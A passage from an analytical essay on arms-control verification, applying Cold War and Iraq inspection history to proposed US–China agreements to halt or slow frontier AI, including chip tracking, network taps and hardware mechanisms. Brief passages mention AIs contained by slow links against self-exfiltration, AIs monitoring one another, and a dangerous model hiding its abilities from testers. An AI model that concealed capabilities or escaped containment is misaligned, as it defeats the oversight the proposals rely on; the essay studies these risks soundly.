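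Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. They reasoned as if trustworthy states nearly always accept inspection, but Iraq's position was closer to the last row of the table above. They had some reason for distrust, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years and planned to resume its weapons work once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted full inspection if it had been safe to do so, and that there would then have been no war in 2003. This assumes that the United States would have settled for disarmament and left Saddam in power.

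Their theory works better for the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. The British Admiralty thought it would soon hear if anyone built a battleship. Nobody could be as confident about aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, or about armies, because countries with conscription could expand theirs quickly. The powers knew that inspectors could check both, since Allied inspectors had done so in Germany after the First World War.

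Britain would not accept the same treatment. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low some of its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried especially about France, which was relying on Britain's promise under the Locarno Treaty to defend it against Germany. The trade-off can therefore apply to friends as well as enemies, since a country may want to hide its weakness from both.

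In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their long-range nuclear forces, but in 1972 they agreed on similar limits in SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. By 1972 the Soviet Union had also greatly enlarged its missile force, so it had less to lose from a freeze.

In the INF talks, the United States at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own plants. The two sides agreed after American negotiators proposed a narrower scheme that protected more secrets. Soviet leaders had meanwhile become less worried about revealing the secrets in their missile plants. The secrets were no less valuable than before, but the leaders had decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country.

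According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. They chose the settings for their variety and did not count every rivalry in which governments might have agreed. A government that wants to keep arming can also use spying as an excuse. If Evangelista is right about 1955, better protection for secrets would not have produced an agreement then.

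### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Another difficulty, which Vaynman and Volpe consider in *Dual Use Deception*, is that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, and governments want to restrain the military uses without giving up the civilian ones. States have nevertheless accepted controls on ships, rockets and nuclear reactors, all of which have civilian uses.

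Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that such controls are harder when the military version of a technology closely resembles the civilian one, because inspectors have to look more closely to tell them apart. They are also harder when the technology sits next to other secrets, because a close look could expose those too. A warship is easy to distinguish from a cargo ship, but a cyber weapon is software that could be on almost any computer.

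Even two stages of the same weapons programme can differ in this way. Inspectors can check a ban on making plutonium or enriched uranium by visiting a few large plants. To check a ban on turning these materials into warheads, they might have to visit many military bases, where tests of a warhead's explosives could pass for ordinary explosives tests. The 2015 agreement let inspectors closely monitor Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics saw this as a loophole, but Iran had reason to fear that inspectors on those bases would help the United States or others choose targets.

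AI has both difficulties. The same compute can train a model to answer customers' questions or to break into a rival's networks, and a data centre looks much the same from outside in either case. It may also contain commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement.

One way around the first difficulty is to ban the civilian version too. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers between the wars could have banned all motor vehicles. Each could have caught violators without inspectors, but they would have had to do without cars and lorries. A halt to all frontier AI development, whatever its purpose, involves a similar trade-off. Inspectors would not have to judge what a model was for, but everyone would lose the benefits of the civilian models they stopped developing.

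### Which came first in the 1980s

The INF Treaty is the best-documented case in which inspection and trust grew together, but the order of events suggests trust came first. Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev accepted inspectors because he had already changed his mind about Reagan.

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and agreed that neither side would seek military superiority. The following year, at talks in Stockholm on military activities in Europe, Gorbachev accepted on-site inspections. The General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB opposed him, and the chief of the General Staff repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of "state treason". Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that after the Reykjavik summit that October, Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in private as he had before. In June 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspections at the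 places where it made and stored INF missiles. The first INF inspectors did not arrive until the summer of 1988, so the trust Gorbachev had in Reagan by then cannot have come from their reports.

This account relies heavily on what participants said later, and they could remember events more favourably than they had judged them at the time. In his memoirs, Gorbachev called an April 1987 meeting with the American Secretary of State, George Shultz, a "milestone". But at the time he told the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new and was too close to the military-industrial complex. Wheeler and colleagues report both versions, and what Gorbachev told the Politburo makes it harder to believe that trust grew steadily from one meeting to the next.

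The Soviet Union's economic troubles offer another explanation, since they gave any leader a reason to cut military spending. Wheeler and colleagues accept that these troubles mattered, but argue that Gorbachev's main rivals for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have continued the confrontation. Their claim is plausible, though nobody can test it.

Wheeler and colleagues also treat a willingness to become vulnerable as the main sign of trust. By that measure, Gorbachev's acceptance of inspectors is itself evidence that he trusted Reagan, so it can hardly be used to test whether trust was necessary. On Coe and Vaynman's account, he could have accepted inspectors simply because he expected them to learn little of military value. Both explanations may be partly true, because a leader who no longer expects an attack will worry less about inspectors learning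 things that would help an attacker.

Wheeler and colleagues concede that Reagan and Gorbachev could not have won over the sceptics in their own governments without inspection. In Reagan's first term, some American officials had assumed that the Soviet Union complied with agreements only to disguise its cheating elsewhere. The analyst Allan Krass pointed out in 1985 that people who believe this will respond to verification by demanding more of it. A clean report cannot persuade someone who thinks a state exploiting the agreement would also have passed inspection. Inspectors probably did more to reassure undecided officials and to give leaders an answer to the others.

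Systematic evidence does not settle whether inspection builds trust. Bonin (2016), in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, compared pairs of nuclear rivals since 1949. He found that whether rivals agree to arms control depends on how the balance of forces combines with the level of hostility and with how similarly the rivals think about nuclear weapons. He did not examine whether inspection later changed their opinions of each other. Yoder and Haynes measured changes of opinion, but their players had no inspectors.

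The later history of the treaties gives little sign that inspection builds lasting trust. Inspections went on for most of the period from 1988 to 2020, but relations between Russia and the United States still deteriorated. They might have deteriorated sooner without inspections, but there is no comparable pair of rivals against which to test this.

### Agreements in bad times

Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that states do not have to trust a rival before negotiating with it, as long as they believe that it too would benefit from an agreement. If good relations had to come first, arms control might be possible only when rivals hardly needed it. Cheating need not end cooperation. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It did not address the violation until 1989,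 but the two superpowers signed the INF Treaty in the meantime.

Egel and Vaynman cite the INF Treaty as an agreement negotiated in tense times. The treaty is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the talks broke down when relations were at their worst and succeeded after they had begun to improve. Bonin has better examples. American and Soviet negotiators discussed a test ban through the Berlin and Cuban crises, and began the SALT talks during the Vietnam War. However, the resulting agreements relied on national technical means, so they do not show that hostile rivals will let each other's inspectors in.

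Sinai is a stronger counterexample because Egypt and Israel accepted inspectors soon after a war, although the inspectors came from the UN and the United States rather than the rival army. Coe and Vaynman suggest that outsiders help because they can report whether a state is complying and keep everything else to themselves, which would avoid the trade-off if both sides trusted the monitor. Iraq did not trust UN inspectors to do this, and the CIA had in fact infiltrated their teams.

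An agreement reached while relations are good can also be useful after they sour. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 revived Eisenhower's proposal and let its members photograph one another's territory from the air. By 2014 the United States had for several years suspected Russia of violating it. But when Russia intervened in Ukraine that year, flights under the treaty gave the United States information that it could show to other governments without revealing its intelligence sources.

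## Proposals for a joint halt in AI development

A government that fears losing control of advanced AI has a reason to stop developing it, but if it stops alone, a rival can carry on and take the lead. Companies have the same problem. Leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said publicly that a collective slowdown would be preferable, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, but competition discourages any developer or country from slowing down alone. Proponents of a joint halt therefore want the United States and China to stop at the same time, with each able to check that the other has stopped.

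In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate how soon rivals could catch up with countries that paused first. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but everyone else carried on, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

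### What each side expects from winning

Scher and colleagues describe a race to superintelligence (AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) as "lose-lose". They think the incentive to cheat is an illusion, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would threaten the country that built it as much as its rival. If both governments believe this, they are in a stag hunt.

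The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma show how strongly they would have to believe it. A state gets 4 for arming alone and 3 for joint restraint. Suppose the winner of the race has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, which Scher and colleagues say many experts consider about right. If x is the payoff from extinction, racing ahead alone is worth an average of

0.9 × 4 + 0.1x,

which is less than 3 if x is below −6. Most governments would presumably rate extinction at least that badly, since being left behind still scores 1. But a government that puts the risk at 1 per cent will prefer to win unless x is below −96, and one that sees no risk is still in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that is convinced of the danger therefore needs inspection to protect it from a rival that is not.

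### Early work on verification

Researchers were working on ways to check AI development before anyone had drafted a treaty to halt it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* traces the field to a 2020 paper, published a month before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. In that paper, researchers from companies, universities and think tanks proposed using computer security and cryptography to make claims about AI development verifiable.

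In 2023 Mauricio Baker drew lessons for AI treaties from nuclear arms control, and Yonadav Shavit proposed enforcing limits on large training runs by monitoring the chips that perform them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites Baker in arguing that nations are more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can check it.

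### A near-complete halt

The institute's draft treaty, published in November 2025, would stop almost all progress in general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. The two would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the system day to day. Countries outside the coalition could not buy AI chips from its members, which would give those countries a reason to join.

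The training limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
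| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

The main limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. The technical body could make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as training for self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

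Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it. Their proposed treaty therefore limits the number of operations used in training, for much the same reason that the SALT negotiators counted silos. The treaty would also presume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so, as under Baruch's plan, inspectors would not have to prove intent.

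A limit on operations would soon become too loose if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now needs a hundred times the permitted computation would fit under the limit in a little over four years.

The treaty would therefore ban research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, training it across small scattered sites, and making AI chips more efficient. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations, and member countries would offer whistleblowers asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers, few enough that monitoring them seems manageable. They admit that a few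 people trying an unusual approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

### Counting the chips

Each country would have to move its larger groups of AI chips to declared sites, or let inspectors monitor them where they were. The rule would cover any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them for inference, which means running existing models. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

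The treaty gives countries 120 days to find and register all these groups. Its appendix has a more gradual schedule, which starts with the largest groups. The middle column shows how long each group would take to reach the main training limit of 10²⁴ operations.

| Computing power, in H100 chips | Time to reach the limit | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
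| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except in the first row, the deadline falls at about the time a group that began training on the first day would reach the limit. The largest data centres could exceed the limit within hours, so inspectors would need to be there from the start. Those sites are easy to find because they are big and use a lot of electricity, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to be watching them before the treaty begins.

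The halt and the first inspections would therefore start together, but inspectors would need up to two years to find the smallest groups of chips. This delay would be less dangerous than finding a few hidden missiles late, because a small group of chips takes so long to produce anything forbidden. But the table applies only if each group works alone. Connecting many small groups could make training much faster, so the treaty also bans research into how to connect them.

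### What either side could do about cheating

Under the draft, a government that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could also ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. But approval would require consensus, and the Council's only members at first would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself.

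The draft partly makes up for this by letting a country act alone. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learned. If either had credible evidence that the other was breaking the treaty's main limits, it could impose sanctions, appeal to the UN Security Council or, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging AI development through cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

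Two nuclear powers would find it hard to rely on that promise. A Chinese government whose data centres had just been bombed might well retaliate despite its promise. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

The response window also depends on how many chips a cheating government can use. If it expelled the inspectors from a data centre with the power of 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run a thousand times larger than the limit in just under four months. With ten such centres together, it would need less than two weeks, which would still leave time for an ultimatum but not for much diplomacy. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more. They chose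 to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they think inspectors can monitor it.

### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, so they outline undated steps towards it. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Both countries would begin tracking chips and researching verification. In the second stage, the two countries would set up secure channels between officials, exchange annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and the locations of their data centres, and give notice of large training runs.

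The third stage is the most important for safety, because the two countries would test ways of checking how chips are used while negotiating the limits. The full treaty would take effect in the fourth stage. The rest of the route is to use the pause to work out how to build superintelligence safely, and then to build it.

As in the McCloy–Zorin stages, inspection would be ready before the limits took effect. A serious drawback of this order is that AI development would continue throughout the first three stages. Scher and colleagues warn that if companies train an AI capable of automating AI research before the treaty begins, inspectors will have to control both the use of existing models and the training of new ones. Chips will also have spread further by then, and governments may have built secret data centres.

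### A supervised advance

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announced a different proposal, called Plan A. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and Plan A is a scenario that describes what the group thinks should happen. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the group's view as that people cannot stop superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

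In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal around 2029. According to *Executive summary*, a reader's account of the plan by hardlyworking1, each country begins by declaring its chips and data centres, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Inspectors would probably be allowed to check that chips are only running existing models. The halt prevents either side from racing ahead during the long negotiations that follow. Training then resumes under joint rules.

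Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the permanent system would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace nearly all the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The equipment for monitoring the data centres does not exist yet and would take a year or two to develop.

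From the early 2030s, companies would train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both countries would raise by the same amount at the same time. These steps are matched as in disarmament, but here the rivals advance together. In the mid-2030s, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts, the countries would stop raising the ceiling. Those AIs would keep working, mainly on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. In the scenario, the AIs solve alignment well enough by 2040 for governments to allow superintelligence. If they did not, the pause could continue.

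The economy would still roughly double every year during the slowdown, so a difference in growth rates could also leave one rival behind. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the American one would grow about nine times as much over ten years ((2.5/2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). The plan therefore has countries limit growth to one doubling a year and confine AI-driven industry to zones that others can monitor.

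### Open research and computers within reach

Plan A would make companies publish how they train their most capable models and what they do in their research data centres, though customers' conversations could stay private. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo argues that openness would improve safety research, expose hidden biases and make the agreement easier to enforce. Openness would also let companies in other countries catch up, which he wants because he thinks it is dangerous for a few companies to control the most powerful AI.

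Each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator, and all the others could see what those companies were doing. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes this as an arms control deal that would let each country take its time over safety without worrying that the others were cutting corners.

Kokotajlo worries that the world will keep adding chips during the pause, so if the deal collapsed, a new race might begin with ten or even a hundred times as much compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI). He therefore wants data centres built after the deal to contain kill switches that the rival controls. They could also be built in third countries near the rival, with the United States building in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. Each side could then destroy the other's computers without killing anyone or attacking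 its rival's territory. The AI Futures Project calls this ability to destroy each other's computers if the deal collapses "mutually assured compute destruction".

Scher and colleagues mention both ideas as possible additions to their treaty but leave them out of the draft. The ideas would make enforcement more credible, because a government would be more willing to flip a switch than to bomb a nuclear power. They would also make the public data centres collateral that a government would lose by cheating, though it might accept that loss if it thought a secret project was about to give it military dominance. Destroying computers would also leave years of published research intact, so the race would restart with better methods than before.

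Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the first step, and told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the United States could safely go first for a while, but its lead would still shrink if Chinese companies could keep building on what they had already learned.

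### Halting or climbing

Both groups want to prevent an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, and both think solving alignment will take much longer than current competition allows. They disagree about whether to build expert-level AI to help solve it. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers would probably need more than ten years without AI help, while a billion trustworthy AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people might finish in a few.

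Scher and colleagues call a similar plan, in which AI companies pause briefly and use AI to automate alignment research, an irresponsible gamble. Early AIs may not be able to solve alignment, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to use. An AI that people cannot yet trust could also give them convincing but bad answers.

Plan A would keep AIs where they cannot do much harm. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with connections so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out through the network. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor it and report anything suspicious to people. Plan A does not claim that these measures would contain a superintelligence, so it would stop increasing AI capabilities at expert level. Advancing to that level is safe only if people can recognise it when they reach it, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict a model's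 abilities before training it. Developers could increase capabilities in small steps and test each new model, but a model that was already dangerous might hide its abilities from the testers.

A long halt has dangers too, which is the main argument for Plan A. Astral Codex Ten points out that agreements between rivals tend to collapse, that some chips will stay hidden, and that better methods will eventually make dangerous AI possible on much smaller computers. AI could also help prevent other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, and a long halt would delay that help. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt even if they later decide on a shorter one.

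The choice between a halt and a supervised advance also affects how much a cheat could gain. Under the draft treaty, a cheat would start with models trained before the halt and would need a great deal of research to reach superintelligence. Under Plan A, by the mid-2030s it would start with AIs as good as the best human experts, which could do much of the remaining research themselves. A supervised advance therefore leaves the honest side less time to respond, unless that side can quickly destroy the cheat's computers.

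The draft treaty would forbid people to publish prohibited research, while under Plan A almost all research would be published. Secrecy would keep useful methods away from hidden projects but make it harder for outsiders to notice dangerous work. A commenter under AI Futures Project's announcement argued that Plan A should restrict the spread of new methods, with the United States and China stationing researchers in each other's laboratories. Someone replied that both governments would then learn of any major breakthrough and could exploit it in secret. Publishing breakthroughs would not prevent this, since secret projects could read about them too.

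The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the plans alone. The AI Futures Project also describes a Plan S, which would shut down advanced AI development, and one of the scenario's authors wrote in the comments that it "might even be better than Plan A". Another contributor to the scenario suggested heavily restricting the supply of chips while letting research continue, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years.

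### Who decides what is too dangerous

A supervised advance requires many more joint decisions than a halt. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A describes in detail how each side could destroy the other's computers but barely covers how they would settle a disagreement before resorting to that.

The essay quotes an episode set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on an AI that keeps learning after its release. This would be very valuable, but the safety checks depend on studying a model before release, and such a model could acquire new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the work is acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, shout and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

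*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement is supposed to replace this sort of confrontation with rules. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure so that the stronger country does not simply get its way. Plan A has no such procedure, and the essay asks whether it therefore amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The essay also argues that the omission is unlikely to be an accident, because China would probably reject any procedure that the United States would accept. If only those two countries vote, nobody can break a tie, and neither may want to give other countries the deciding vote.

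The threat to destroy computers has its own problems. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but experts might argue for months about whether an AI project has become dangerous. A government might also use the threat for reasons that have nothing to do with AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' computers.

One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but argued that even without a fixed procedure, open research and the ability to destroy each other's computers would be a significant improvement on the present situation. The critic answered that leaders would be reluctant to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how disputes would be settled. The reply makes a reasonable case for Plan A over an unregulated race, but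 it does not specify what either government would be agreeing to.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A is attractive in Beijing but hard to accept in Washington, because it gives China access to research and time to catch up. A deal that preserved the American lead would appeal to Washington but be hard for Beijing to accept.

The draft treaty's decision procedure works mainly by blocking change. The limits can be loosened only if the United States and China agree, so a stalemate keeps the halt in place. Tightening them also requires both countries' agreement, although the head of the technical body can tighten them alone for thirty days in an emergency. If methods kept improving despite the research ban, either government could block a stricter limit, and the halt would gradually weaken without either side breaking the treaty.

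## How each side would check that AI work had stopped

Both the draft treaty and Plan A require each government to know how the other is using its computers. This is harder than checking missiles. Under the INF Treaty, a missile in the wrong place was itself a violation, but both plans allow AI chips, and one chip can run a permitted model and train a forbidden one on the same day.

Software is also easy to copy. A government cannot prove that it has deleted the last copy of a model that fits on a few ordinary drives, as it can prove that it has destroyed a missile by doing so in front of inspectors. A small hidden stock of chips becomes more dangerous each year as training methods improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that developers are learning to train one model across many data centres, so a government that cheats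 may not need to gather its chips in one conspicuous place.

### What gives a large project away

Inspectors' main advantage is that frontier AI needs a great deal of equipment. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that outsiders can measure compute and that only a few companies have enough of it for frontier AI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained about $7 billion of hardware and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If the trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts.

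*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the think tank RAND, considers how to monitor projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors have to establish that declared chips are doing only what their owner claims, and that the owner has no large undeclared stock. The paper describes six layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. The first three still need a lot of research, but governments could start using the other three fairly soon.

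### Declaring and counting chips

Each government would first declare how many chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, since it requires access but no new technology. These inspections would provide the kind of initial count that McCloy wanted for missiles in 1961, but they would not reveal what the chips were computing.

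Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. They could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. A state that extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place, so this method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

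Inspectors at factories cannot count chips that have already left. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute. China might declare these chips once an agreement had made them lawful, but if it wanted to hide some chips, those with false or missing sales records would be the obvious choice.

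### Finding undeclared sites

Governments can look for undeclared sites without anyone's permission. Satellites can photograph large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and analysts can compare the images with the sites a country has declared. Spies and intercepted messages may reveal what a building is for. Electricity and sales records also help, though another country may have to hand them over.

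These methods work best against large sites. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, 30,000 H100s would draw about 42 megawatts. Analysts might notice that much power going to a building with no obvious purpose. If the owner divided the chips among ten existing factories, each would need only about 4 megawatts more, which could pass for ordinary industrial use.

In February 2026, Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* relayed a report that American officials believed the Chinese company DeepSeek had a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Nvidia's latest chips, though they were unsure how it had obtained them. If the officials were right, export controls failed to stop the chips but intelligence found the site, which is a good reason to use both. A government evading a treaty would probably hide its data centres more carefully.

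Intelligence agencies already monitor AI work in other countries. Harack and colleagues think this monitoring can reveal the general pattern of a country's investment in computing but little about the computations it runs. Baker and colleagues note that other governments find intelligence evidence hard to check, so it may convince only the country that collected it.

### Inspecting a data centre

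Inspectors inside a declared data centre can count the chips, examine the cables and see whether the machines are on. If the agreement requires the owner to switch the machines off, a power meter is enough to check compliance. It is much harder to check that the machines are only running existing models.

Training and inference draw power in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could use these patterns to catch a government trying to disguise one as the other, unless they could first see some of the code and learn what undisguised work looks like.

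Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to restrict the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires sending out only a little text, but training a model across several groups would be slow because they must repeatedly exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at one byte each, sending one update at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, and sending a thousand would take more than three years.

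Data centres could probably slow their connections with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. But a cheat could compress training updates or exchange them less often, and slow connections would also hinder permitted work that produces a lot of data, such as generating video. In its suggestions for further work on the plan, the *Plan A* team says equipment to restrict existing data centres to inference is partly in progress.

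### Recording traffic and repeating the work

To check what chips are computing, inspectors could use taps to record the data that passes between them. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price. Far more data flows between the chips inside, so inspectors would have to record random samples of it, and the taps for this would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's price. For a $7 billion data centre, that is less than $700,000 for the outside connections and $14 million to $105 million for the inside ones.

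These recordings would contain customers' messages and trade secrets. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a procedure in which the owner keeps the recordings and gives inspectors only a signed hash of each one. A hash is a short code, computed from the recording, that changes if anyone alters the recording but does not reveal its contents. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the owner must put the matching recordings into a secure computer system. The system checks them against what the owner declared and gives inspectors the result in a form both sides agreed on beforehand.

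The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes rerunning the recorded work on computers with no connection to outside networks. If the results don't match the recordings, the owner has probably lied about what the chips were doing.

Random sampling detects large violations more easily than small ones. If 1 per cent of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record. If only one record in 10,000 is false, inspectors need to sample about 30,000 for the same chance.

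Inspectors must also check that the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and verified work explains 99 per cent of their time. The unexplained 1 per cent is equivalent to 100 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's main training limit in 117 days. A cheat could free up more time by declaring a deliberately slow program and using the hours the work did not need. Baker and colleagues therefore want better estimates of how long each job should take, and sensors to measure how heavily the chips were used.

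Even honestly reported work may be difficult to repeat exactly. The same model can give slightly different results on two runs because its chips do the arithmetic in a different order. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this, but inspectors would still need to tell whether a difference was innocent or hid a violation.

### Protecting secrets during the check

Each side has reason to distrust the computers that repeat the work. If the inspectors supply them, the computers might send the owner's secrets back to the inspectors, and if the owner supplies them, they might report false results. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides set up a data centre that both have verified. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computers "a tall order". The newer working paper tries to avoid needing them by having each side secure its own simple devices, which compute hashes,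 compare results and control what information leaves.

Limiting how fast data can leave protects AI models better than it protects ideas. At 1,000 bits a second, a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years to leak, while a 20-page description of a valuable new training method would take about eight minutes.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a possible cryptographic alternative. They show that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it, but they still require far more computation than the work they check. The working paper keeps them as an option for when they improve.

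A data centre could also leak information past the taps, for example by varying the timing of its messages or hiding data in the labels that guide them through the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes equipment to block these leaks, and estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

By mid-2026, engineers were testing parts of these systems. Amodo, a hardware company, was building a pilot that would record and repeat work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A start-up called Lucid Computing was running a test site where a government-funded team tried to defeat the equipment and published the results, including failures. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, researchers had mostly agreed on a minimal system that could be added to existing data centres. They had not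 shown that it would work on hundreds of thousands of chips owned by a hostile government.

### Chips that report on themselves

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could record and report how much compute a job used, what data it used and how it trained a model, without giving inspectors the model. The chips could also report how many other chips they were connected to, which matters because frontier training needs fast links between many chips.

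Baker and colleagues think features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any layer. Some chips already have features that let them run only approved software or keep data hidden from the computer's operator, though older chips might need replacing. But a state can examine its own chips in a laboratory for as long as it likes and may find a way to make them report false information. It would also have to trust the country that designed the chips not to have added a secret way in, which is a serious problem for an agreement between the United States and China while so many of the best chips are American designs.

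An intermediate option is to put a secure processor beside each chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The device could also limit which other chips its chip connects to. Because a device that can restrict a rival's chips might also be used to coerce that rival, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it for enforcement.

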